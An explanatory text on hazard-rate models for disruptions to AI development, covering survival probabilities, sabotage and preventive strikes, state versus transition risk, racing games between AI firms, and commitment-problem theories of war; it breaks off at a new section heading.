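# Hazard models for disruptions triggered by AI capability: state-dependent, self-exciting and race models

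## Hazard rates and disruptions that AI progress itself provokes

A hazard model gives the probability per unit of time that an event happens now, and this probability can rise or fall with circumstances. Actuaries use hazard models for deaths, engineers for machine failures and seismologists for earthquakes. This section covers disruptions, which are discrete events that interrupt AI development or the economy around it, such as the sabotage of a laboratory, an armed attack on a data centre or a cut-off in the supply of chips.

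AI forecasts usually show capability rising steadily until it reaches a milestone, but disruptions can interrupt that rise. Some disruptions would happen regardless of what AI systems could do, while AI progress itself would provoke others. For example, a government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before the rival gets there. In that case, faster progress is also more likely to be disrupted, so a forecaster cannot estimate the pace of progress and the risk of disruption separately. Hazard models can represent this dependence.

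### From a rate to a probability

The hazard rate, λ, is the probability per unit of time that a disruption happens now, given the history so far. Over a short period, the probability of a disruption is roughly the rate times the length of the period, so if λ is 5% a year, the probability on any one day is 0.05/365, or about 1 in 7,300. A yearly rate need not last a year, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour. The rate can also exceed 100% a year, since a rate of 2 per year means an average of two events a year.

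The simplest model, the Poisson process, keeps the hazard rate λ constant and assumes that what happens in one period doesn't affect any other. If λ is 5% a year, we can approximate the chance of five years without a disruption by dividing them into 60 months. Each month passes without a disruption with probability 1 − 0.05/12, and because the months are independent, the chance that all 60 do is (1 − 0.05/12)^60 = 77.84%. As the intervals get shorter, the answer approaches e^(−0.05 × 5) = 77.88%, where e ≈ 2.718. This is the survival probability, the chance that no event has happened by a given time. The chance of at least one disruption in five years is therefore about 22%.

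Adding 5% five times gives 25%, or 0.25 expected disruptions. The probability of at least one is lower, at 22%, because more than one disruption can occur. Under the Poisson process, there is a 19.5% chance of exactly one disruption in the five years and a 2.6% chance of two or more. The process is also memoryless, so after ten years without a disruption, the chance of at least one in the next five is still 22%.

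When the hazard rate changes over time, the cumulative hazard replaces the product λ × T. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the period (its integral), and the survival probability is e to the minus the cumulative hazard. Suppose the rate is 1% in the first year, then 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. These add up to 25%, so the chance of a disruption within five years is 22%, the same as with a constant rate of 5%. But the risk comes later, with a 3.9% chance of a disruption in the first two years, compared with 9.5% at the constant rate.

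*Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015), a survey of the mathematics of events that cluster in time, gives the older textbook definition of the hazard as f/(1 − F). Here f is the probability density of the waiting time until the next event, and F is the probability that the event has already happened. Dividing by 1 − F limits the calculation to cases where the event has not yet happened. For example, few people die at 105 because few live that long, but the hazard of death at that age is very high. Similarly, a constant hazard of 20% a year leaves only a 3% chance that the first disruption falls in the tenth year, although the hazard in that year, if no disruption has happened yet, is as high as in the first. Laub, Taimre and Pollett prefer to define the quantity as the expected rate of arrivals given the past, and call it the conditional intensity. Intensity and hazard rate are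 the same thing, and intensity is the usual word when events can repeat.

The survival formula assumes a known hazard path, and with AI the path is hardly ever known. A forecaster might think it equally likely that the hazard of a rival attacking an AI project is zero and that it is 10% a year. The average is 5% a year, and a known hazard of 5% would give a 22% chance of an attack within five years. The forecaster's chance is just under 20%, because the probability of five years without an attack is the average of 100% and 60.7%, or 80.3%. In general, for the same average cumulative hazard, uncertainty about it lowers the probability of at least one event. After five years without an attack, the forecaster should put 62% on the hazard being zero, and the estimated hazard falls from 5% to 3.8% a year even though the true hazard has not changed.

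### Provoked and unprovoked disruptions

An earthquake near a chip plant is an unprovoked disruption, because AI progress does not affect its hazard rate. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran is a more recent example. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the closure raised electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia, where chip factories and data centres depend on that electricity. American prices stayed stable because US gas export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid the gas away. The growth of AI can make such events more damaging, since more of the economy then depends on the same plants, but it does not make them more frequent.

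A provoked disruption is one whose hazard rate depends on AI progress. The clearest candidate is sabotage of a project that a rival thinks is close to a decisive advantage. Another is a preventive attack, made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covered a report by Jacob Stokes, an Obama-era national security adviser, on military strikes against Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. According to Wilkins, Stokes urges the United States to begin preparing drills, while WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that he proposes targeted strikes outright. One analyst's proposal is not evidence of how likely a strike is, but it illustrates the mechanism, because the reason for acting is the target's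 expected breakthrough.

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and would still hit the island where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States would probably lose Taiwanese production for the duration of the war but keep TSMC's factory in Arizona. The United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China, whose own chip industry is not yet very competitive, so it might keep its advantage in computing power. According to the post, Chinese chip factories have a good chance of surviving if the conflict is not centrally about AI. The motive for a war can therefore affect its damage as well as its probability.

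When a disruption could arise from either AI or other causes, the natural model adds the two hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that war over Taiwan has a hazard of 2% a year for long-standing reasons and that rivalry over AI adds 1%. The chance of war within five years is then 14%, against 9.5% without the AI hazard, and if war comes, the probability that AI rivalry caused it is one in three under this model. Real wars have mixed motives, so historians might never agree on which cause was responsible, and that makes the AI hazard hard to estimate even after a war.

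A forecaster with a projected curve for AI capability can account for earthquakes afterwards, by multiplying in a survival probability estimated from the seismic record. For disruptions that AI progress provokes, the forecaster has to model capability and hazard together, because capability sets the hazard and each event changes the later path of capability, which changes the hazard again.

### Trigger, function and effect

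A model of provoked disruptions needs three parts. One is a trigger variable, the quantity that potential attackers or markets respond to. It could be the capability level (A, a single number for how capable the best AI systems are), the speed at which that level rises (v), or the perceived lead, which is how far ahead one side believes a rival to be and may differ from the true gap.

The model then needs a function that turns the trigger into a hazard rate. A hazard that depends on current conditions in this way is called state-dependent. The shape of the function matters more than its present value. If the hazard is 1% a year today and A quadruples, a hazard proportional to A rises to 4% a year, while one proportional to the square of A rises to 16%. We can't distinguish the two functions from a record of quiet years at today's level of A, because both give 1% there.

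The remaining part is the effect of an event. Severity is the size of the damage, in lives, money or computing power. Setback is the capability progress the target loses, measured in months. One can be large when the other is small. A burnt-down data centre might be a modest financial loss but delay its owner by many months. A silent theft of research files might not delay the victim at all, yet still change the whole race.

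With the three parts in place, a simulation runs in small steps:

1. Move capability forward by one month along its curve.
2. Read off the trigger variable and compute the hazard rate.
3. Draw a random number to decide whether a disruption happens this month. At a hazard of 12% a year the chance is about 1%.
4. If one happens, apply the severity and the setback, then carry on from the new position.

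Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates for any milestone that accounts for disruptions. The results depend on how the last step models a setback. A six-month setback can mean that the target falls back to its capability level of six months earlier, as when an attacker destroys trained models, or that it makes no progress for six months, as when chips stop arriving. Both delay a milestone by six months, but they can affect the hazard differently. If the hazard depends on the capability level, falling back lowers the risk of another attack, while a standstill leaves it unchanged. If the hazard depends on the speed of progress, a standstill removes the provoked part of the hazard for as long as it lasts.

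International Futures, a global forecasting model from the University of Denver, is a long-standing example of this kind of modelling outside AI. It represents the threat between any two states as the probability of a militarised dispute. It computes that probability both from the pair's historical record and from changes in factors that earlier research has linked to disputes, and the user chooses which should dominate. The model separates threats from outcomes, since a threat may lead to conflict, war or nothing. Modellers of AI disruptions can borrow this structure but not the historical record, because no pair of states has yet been through a race to AGI.

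### How current takeoff models treat disruptions

Takeoff models project how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do a growing share of the work, including the work of improving AI. Two of the best documented contain no disruption hazard. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, a single planner invests to maximise consumption over time. The equation for the total stock of effective computing power has terms for investment, better software and steady depreciation, but none for a sudden loss. Supply limits enter as costs that rise when computing capacity expands quickly, or as caps set by the user. An optional uncertainty add-on covers only how much computing power full automation will take. The paper lists strategic behaviour by competing AI firms among the model's limitations, and a model with one planner has no rival to sabotage. Epoch AI describes the results as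 conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project stresses that the model leaves things out, and its forecasters correct for some of these omissions by judgement. One moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, and made all its forecasts conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The updated model can show the effect of a policy that cuts computing power, so a user could enter the damage from a disruption by hand, but the model gives no probability that one occurs.

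Forecasting on the condition that no disruption occurs is defensible, and it makes the output useful for hazard modelling. Such a forecast gives the path the trigger variable takes before any disruption, and the survival formula adds up the hazard along that path. But the conditional date is misleading if read as an unconditional prediction. If a takeoff model puts a milestone three years away and the hazard of disruption averages 10% a year until then, the chance of a disruption before the milestone is 26%.

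The forecasters behind these conditional dates expect disruptions along the way. Their group, which also published the month-by-month scenario AI 2027, runs tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and companies during a race to superintelligence. They report that cyberattacks always occur, that Taiwan is sometimes the target of an invasion and that a few games escalate to a world war. Players face no real consequences and may prefer dramatic moves, so these frequencies are poor estimates of any hazard rate. The games do show that people who think through the strategic situation step by step repeatedly arrive at the events that the equations leave out.

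A model without disruptions in effect sets the hazard rate λ to zero, and the Poisson process sets it to a constant. The hazard can also vary in four ways. It can depend on current conditions, rising or falling with capability, speed or a perceived lead. It can result from rivals' choices as they weigh the gain from sabotage against the risk of retaliation. It can depend on past events, as in a self-exciting process (the standard form is the Hawkes process), where each disruption temporarily raises the hazard of further ones. Finally, it can depend on a regime, such as "calm" or "tense", that lasts for months or years and has its own hazard rate.

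## Risk that depends on the level of capability or on the speed of progress

A hazard rate can depend on the capability level, A, or on the speed at which that level rises, v. If it depends on the level, a project at a given level runs the same risk each month however quickly it got there, and the risk continues if progress stops. If it depends on speed, the risk ends when progress stops. For example, a government that fears what a rival's existing AI systems could do to its power grid has a reason to attack for as long as those systems run, so the hazard of such an attack depends on the level. If the government instead reacts to sudden breakthroughs but gets used to systems that have been around for a year, the hazard depends on speed.

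If AI progress doubles in speed, a disruption before AI reaches a given milestone may become less likely, equally likely or more likely, depending on how strongly the hazard responds to speed.

### The chance of a disruption before a milestone

One formula covers both kinds of dependence:

λ = c · A^a · v^b

The constant c sets the overall scale. The exponent a gives the response to the level: the hazard is proportional to A if a = 1 and to the square of A if a = 2. The exponent b does the same for speed, and b = 0 means that speed has no direct effect. At constant speed, we can find the cumulative hazard between a starting level and a milestone in three steps:

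1. Climbing a small distance dA takes dA/v years.
2. The hazard over that time is c · A^a · v^b × dA/v, which equals c · A^a · v^(b−1) × dA.
3. Adding up these small amounts from the starting level to the milestone gives v^(b−1) times a number that depends only on c, a and the two levels.

Suppose the hazard rate at each capability level is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power b. A faster project spends less time at each level, so the exponent on speed in the cumulative hazard over a given range of capability is b − 1. Doubling the speed throughout that range therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(b−1), which halves it if b = 0, leaves it unchanged if b = 1 and doubles it if b = 2.

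Suppose A rises from 1 to 3 at one unit a year, with a = 1 and c = 0.05. The hazard starts at 5% a year, ends at 15% and averages 10% over the two years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of at least one disruption is 18%. If the speed doubles, the climb takes one year.

| Exponent on speed | Average hazard at double speed | Cumulative hazard over the one-year climb | Chance of at least one disruption |
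|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 10% a year | 0.1 | 10% |
| b = 1 | 20% a year | 0.2 | 18% |
| b = 2 | 40% a year | 0.4 | 33% |

The exponent a affects when the risk arrives but not whether speeding up helps. Values of b between 0 and 1 are easy to misread because faster progress makes disruptions more frequent even though it makes each milestone safer to reach. If b = 0.5, doubling the speed raises the hazard per year by 41% and lowers the cumulative hazard before the milestone by 29%.

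The effect of acceleration also depends on whether risk is measured up to a capability level or up to a date. With b = 0, doubling the speed cuts the chance of a disruption before A reaches 3 from 18% to 10%. But it raises the chance of a disruption within two years from 18% to 26%, because A climbs from 1 to 5 in that time and the average hazard is 15% a year. Two forecasters using the same model and parameters can therefore disagree about whether acceleration is dangerous because one is thinking of a milestone and the other of a date.

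Uneven progress also raises risk when b is above 1. Suppose the hazard is 10% × v² a year, whatever the level of capability. Two years at one unit a year give a cumulative hazard of 0.2. A year's pause followed by a year at double speed covers the same distance but gives a cumulative hazard of 0.4, all of it in the second year. Under this assumption, a pause that ends in a rush to catch up is riskier than no pause. If b = 1, the two paths carry the same risk.

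### Smooth, threshold and saturating forms

A power of A is only one way for the hazard to rise with capability. The table compares four invented functions that all give a hazard of 1% a year at A = 1. In the last column, A doubles every six months, so it takes two years to rise from 1 to 16.

| Form | Hazard per year | At A = 4 | At A = 16 | Chance of a disruption between A = 1 and A = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
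| Proportional | 1% × A | 4% | 16% | 10.3% |
| Logarithmic | 1%, plus one point for each doubling of A | 3% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Saturating | 10% × A/(A + 9) | 3.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Threshold | 1% below A = 8, then 20% | 1% | 20% | 10.9% |

The proportional and threshold forms give nearly the same chance of a disruption over the two years, but the threshold form puts more of that risk after A reaches 8. Before then, the chance is 4.9% in the proportional form and 1.5% in the threshold form, whose hazard then jumps twentyfold in a day. The logarithmic and saturating forms are hard to tell apart here but diverge later, because the saturating hazard never exceeds 10% a year, whereas the logarithmic one keeps rising by one percentage point with every doubling of A.

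*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk from AI, uses both of these slower forms. In one, the hazard rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth adds only a fixed amount to it each year. In the other, the hazard rises with consumption but stays below a fixed ceiling. The paper presents both as conservative choices but still warns sharply about extinction, since even a bounded hazard adds up to a large risk if it lasts long enough.

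An unknown threshold behaves differently from a known one. Suppose a rival government will attack as soon as A crosses an unannounced red line and, given no attack so far, there is a 5% chance that the line lies within the next unit of A. A project that raises A by v units a year then faces a hazard of 5% × v a year. The attack depends only on the level of A, but the hazard is proportional to speed (b = 1), so doubling the speed leaves the risk per milestone unchanged. Stopping ends the risk because the levels already passed are safe.

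### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state and grows with the time spent there. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new state. In the formula above, b = 0 is a state risk, and b = 1 is a transition risk in which the danger of each step does not depend on how quickly it is taken.

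Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the distinction to technology as a whole. They study existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They begin with a pure state risk, where the hazard is positive at every technology level and depends only on that level. As above, they add up the hazard over technology levels instead of over time. Each level then contributes its hazard divided by the speed of progress at that level, so faster progress reduces every contribution. A jump from one level to a higher one removes the contributions of the levels in between. The yearly hazard may rise after the jump, and people at the time may conclude that it was a mistake, but the jump raises the chance of long-term survival, or leaves it at zero if catastrophe was already inevitable.

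In this model, if technology stands still at a level with any positive hazard, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

They also give an example in which acceleration does harm. Suppose the hazard is the technology level times a protection factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, because safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Many protections against provoked disruptions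 probably work this way. Governments need years to negotiate an inspection regime or harden a data centre, and faster AI progress would not necessarily shorten that time.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, a planner can use policy to lower the hazard by giving up consumption. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. With their illustrative parameters, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap forward equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The eventual fall in the hazard depends on a single planner who bears all the risk, so growing richer may not make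 two governments that fear each other's AI projects safer in the same way.

When the risk lies in the transitions, acceleration no longer has an advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard in the same form as λ above, with an added term for policy. Without policy, the result again depends on whether b is below, equal to or above 1. They class the economist Charles Jones's models as transition risk. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe, and in 2024 he modelled the trade-off between growth from AI and the risk of extinction.

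A simplified calculation shows that the extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends on how much people value extra consumption. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society keeps developing it, each of those years carries a 1% hazard of extinction, and stopping ends both the growth and the hazard. Suppose also that society values a year of life at six times its present annual consumption. If a 10% rise in consumption is always worth the same, however rich people already are, society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would by then be 55 times its starting level, and the chance of extinction along the way would be 33%. If people care less about such gains as they get richer (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

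This calculation assumes that stopping is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. If any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. For example, suppose the hazard is 2% a year from existing technology plus 0.5% × v² from new technology, where v is the number of units climbed per year, and the climb is ten units. At one unit a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.25, because the project spends ten years exposed to the existing risk. At four units a year it is also 0.25, because faster progress adds more risk from new technology. The cumulative hazard is lowest at two units a year, where it is 0.2.

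2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revised paper, concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The paper's introduction, which 2PM quotes, says more carefully that faster growth increases transition risk whenever the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In the example above, every speed over two units a year is too fast. Whether AI progress is now faster or slower than its safest speed depends on two coefficients that nobody has measured.

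Slowing down may also reduce risk by giving protective work more time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Slower progress adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, while a pause removes step risk but not state risk. However, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard of losing control of AI below a limit close to 1% and to cause a delay of no more than 12 months, which represents the lead over a rival.

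In the paper's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the laboratory has 30 months in all. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so the laboratory has to halve the hazard almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17. Both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

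Gan proposes learning first and developing afterwards. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, at the lowest research productivity for which it can meet both commitments. Under it, customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. These figures, including the 75%, rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, not data.

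Total risk accumulates over time even under a monthly ceiling on the hazard. A laboratory that spent all 30 months at a hazard of 1% a month would have a 26% chance of catastrophe, so a regulator who allows more time also needs the hazard to stay well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### How far two rivals carry a dangerous technology

A single planner can choose when to stop, but a competing firm must also consider what its rival will do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes how far two firms will push a technology that endangers both of them. Each firm advances at the same fixed speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard of a disaster rises or stays the same as the more advanced firm's technology improves, and it is zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently reduces both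 firms' profits to zero.

A firm should keep developing as long as the yearly percentage gain in its profits exceeds the yearly hazard. If another year of development would permanently raise profits by 30%, the firm should continue at a hazard of 10% a year and stop once the hazard reaches 30%. The gain depends on the rival, so Fudenberg and Koh use two hypothetical firms to bound how far the race goes. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop if its rival had made no progress.

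If each firm can see at once when the other stops, no equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own alone) goes beyond the ceiling. There, even a firm that expects its rival to stay put would rather stop. Each firm also knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. The floor follows from an assumption that advancing is worth at least as much, in proportion, when the rival is further ahead. Under this assumption, the last firm still developing has at least as strong an incentive to continue as a monopolist.

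In one example, two firms compete for shares of a market that grows with their technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and rises by about 49% with each further unit. In the values Fudenberg and Koh plot, the floor is 1.9 units and the ceiling is 3.5. The cumulative hazard implies a 44% chance of disaster before the floor and 78% before the ceiling. In the equilibrium they compute for moderate rivalry, the firms stop together at the ceiling. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that firms with perfect information about each other can still run most of the risk before they stop. A higher hazard lowers both limits, and fiercer rivalry raises the ceiling.

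Real firms may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives, during which the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the hazard. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, the average delay has to be more than 15 times as long as a race would last on average before ending in disaster. When news travels quickly, the firms stop, but each would prefer to stop second, and they overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the delay.

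Doubt about the rival's motives does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops whatever happens. With the same numerical values and an average delay of two units, the formulas in the paper give three cases:

- If each firm gives the other less than a 9% chance of being rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
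- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. At 8% trust, speeding up detection initially removes the equilibrium in which both firms stop together, because each would rather wait and check that the other has stopped. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when detection is about four times faster.

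Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens if the hazard persists after both firms stop, which turns the transition risk into a state risk. Stopping no longer removes the hazard, so a firm that goes further is worse off only to the extent that the hazard rises. The firm compares its proportional gain in profits with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. A high but flat hazard gives it no reason to stop, and raising the hazard by the same amount at every capability level prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little future profit to lose. In the market-share example, this ratio never reaches 0.4, while the gain from advancing is 0.8 when the firms are level, so a race that would have stopped at the ceiling now has no stopping point.

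### Racing and pacing around a moving safety threshold

The companion paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the hazard depend on how far AI has run ahead of safety. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to one, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed g between those limits. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and can rise with the distance. If firms pause above the threshold, the hazard lasts until the threshold catches up. Firms can resume development after a pause.

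The hazard contains no term for speed, but speed matters because it widens the gap between capability and the threshold. Suppose the threshold rises by one unit a year, the hazard is 5% a year for each unit above it, and a milestone is four units away. A firm that starts at the threshold and moves at one unit a year runs no risk. At two units a year it reaches the milestone after two years, with a 10% chance of disaster on the way. At four units a year it arrives after one year, with a 7% chance, because it is exposed for less time. But it must then wait three years for the threshold to catch up, compared with two years for a firm moving at two units a year. Including the wait, the chance of disaster is 18% at two units a year and 26% at four, so a forecast that stops at the milestone ranks the two speeds in the wrong order.

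The firms' profits grow at rate α with their own capability and shrink at rate β with their rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold move along it together. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, changing one:

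- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Racing gains 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time, which raises both firms' profits at the rate α − β, and the hazard is too low to outweigh this gain.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by spending some time at the threshold.
- Between the two values, both are equilibria.

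In the paper's example of the middle region, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold moves at half the maximum speed. The cut-offs are therefore 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Pacing forever from the threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm, against about 0.34 for racing, so both prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and the technology alone does not determine whether they pace or race.

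Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps mainly because pacing then slows growth less. But it cannot rule out racing on its own, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance between capability and safety, racing remains an equilibrium at low hazards even if safety advances at almost the maximum speed. Firms also cannot start pacing if safety has fallen too far behind, because the leader would rather accept the risk and keep its lead than wait so long for safety to catch up.

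Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain. Firms use models internally before releasing them, and rivals see only the released models. During that lag, a firm that has promised to pace can race unnoticed and build up a lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the effective hazard lies in the middle region and the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α, firms can keep pacing only if the lag is below a critical length. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a critical length of about 0.6 units of time, a little over half the average time to disaster in a race. Placing an outside evaluator in each firm would shorten the lag and so make pacing possible in more cases. If the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off, pacing fails even when rivals can see all progress immediately.

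### When the disruption is not the end

The disaster in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers hits both firms and ends everything. Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study events that can happen only once. Sabotage and chip embargoes are usually recoverable and may hit only one side, which changes the models in several ways.

Firms will accept more disruptions if each one does less harm, so milder disruptions can cause more total damage. Suppose each disruption permanently halves both firms' profits instead of ending them. For firms that care only about average profits, this has the same effect on the race as a terminal disaster with half the hazard. In the market-share example, the ceiling rises from 3.5 units to 5.2, and the expected number of disruptions before the firms stop rises from 1.5 to 3.5. On average, 17% of profits survive, compared with 22% in the terminal case, although the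 firms end up with better technology.

Recoverable disruptions can also repeat. Suppose a project would take five years without interruption, the hazard is 20% a year, and each disruption destroys one year's progress. On average the project takes 6.25 years and suffers 1.25 disruptions, because it can be disrupted again while it regains lost ground. In a level-dependent model, the project faces the hazard of each lost level again as it recovers, just as a world reset to 1924 would have to live through its dangerous decades again. In a model with an unknown threshold, regaining those levels is safe if the threshold is a technical fact, since the project has already passed through them without disaster. But if the threshold is a rival's red line, the rival may well attack again at the same level.

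Firms also have less reason for restraint when a disruption would hit only one of them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when a disaster would end both firms' profits, each firm's wish to avoid it also protects its rival. An attack on one firm's data centre would not end the other's profits and might even bring it customers. The other firm then has no reason to slow down to protect the target, and if it is behind, it may have a reason to carry out the attack itself.

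## Risk that depends on a perceived lead

A government that fears a rival's AI project can act only on the lead it believes the rival has. This perceived lead may differ from the true lead, which is usually counted in months of progress. A government considering an attack also has to forecast the expected shift in power, meaning how much less it could win by force later than it could now. A large perceived lead does not always imply a large expected shift. A government might believe its rival is a year ahead and still feel safe because it thinks its nuclear weapons will deter the rival whatever the rival builds.

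In the Second World War, American officials feared that Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb. The Americans were in fact ahead. Physicists in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and German physicists never did. The expected shift was still enormous, since a German bomb might have decided the war, and fear of a German lead contributed to the commando sabotage of the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, say the Americans pressed on partly because they were uncertain about German progress, even though some physicists still worried that a test could ignite the atmosphere.

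Estimates of the expected shift in power are hard to find. *Commitment Problems*, an online teaching chapter, measures shifts in power between pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 using the Composite Index of National Capability, a score between 0 and 1. The index is based on number of soldiers, military spending, population, energy use and steel production, so a breakthrough in AI would barely change it.

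### Why a declining state may prefer to fight now

War costs both sides something that a settlement would save. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway. One of his answers concerns shifts in power, and Robert Powell generalised it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The argument rests on five premises:

- Two states share a benefit, such as control of a region, that is worth 1 unit a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it for good.
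- The declining state would win a war with probability q₁ this year and with a lower probability, q₂, from next year on.
- A war costs the declining state c units whenever it happens.
- Each state values a unit next year at δ units today. With δ = 0.9, the whole benefit for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 units.
- Both states know all these numbers, but nobody can force either of them to keep a promise.

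Fighting now is worth q₁/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the whole unit. From next year on, the rising state needs to offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is q₂/(1 − δ) − c. The declining state therefore prefers to fight now if

q₁/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ × [q₂/(1 − δ) − c]

Suppose that c is 1 and the declining state has a 50% chance of winning this year. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 units. If its chance will fall to 45%, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the rising state can concede enough to prevent an attack. If its chance will fall to 40%, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and the declining state attacks. The threshold for attacking is a fall to about 43%.

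Both states would be better off with a deal. If the war also costs the rising state 1 unit, each ends up with 4 units, whereas in peace they would have had 10 to share. The declining state needs the whole of this year's benefit and a position worth 3.33 units next year to match the 4 units it could get by fighting. The rising state would gladly promise that. But next year the declining state could get only 3 units by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to give it more than 3. The declining state foresees this and attacks, even if the promise is sincere. Better intelligence would not help, because neither state is mistaken about anything.

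Powell showed that the problem does not depend on who makes the offers. No division of the benefit will keep the peace if the rising state can later secure so much that the declining state would be left with less than it can get by fighting now.

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the same fall from 50% to 40% takes two years, with a stop at 45%. For the declining state, fighting is worth 4 units in the first year and waiting is worth up to 4.15. In the second year, fighting is worth 3.5 and waiting up to 3.7. The rising state can now offer enough to prevent war in both years. The political scientists Kim and Morrow made a related objection in 1992 to theories that predict war when a challenger overtakes a dominant power. They argued that if both sides foresee the shift, the dominant state can make concessions as the challenger grows, which keeps grievances from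 building up into a major war. In the numerical example, gradual concessions prevent war as long as each year's concessions are large enough to make up for that year's decline. AI could make this harder if a lead turned into military power within months.

### From a decision to a hazard rate

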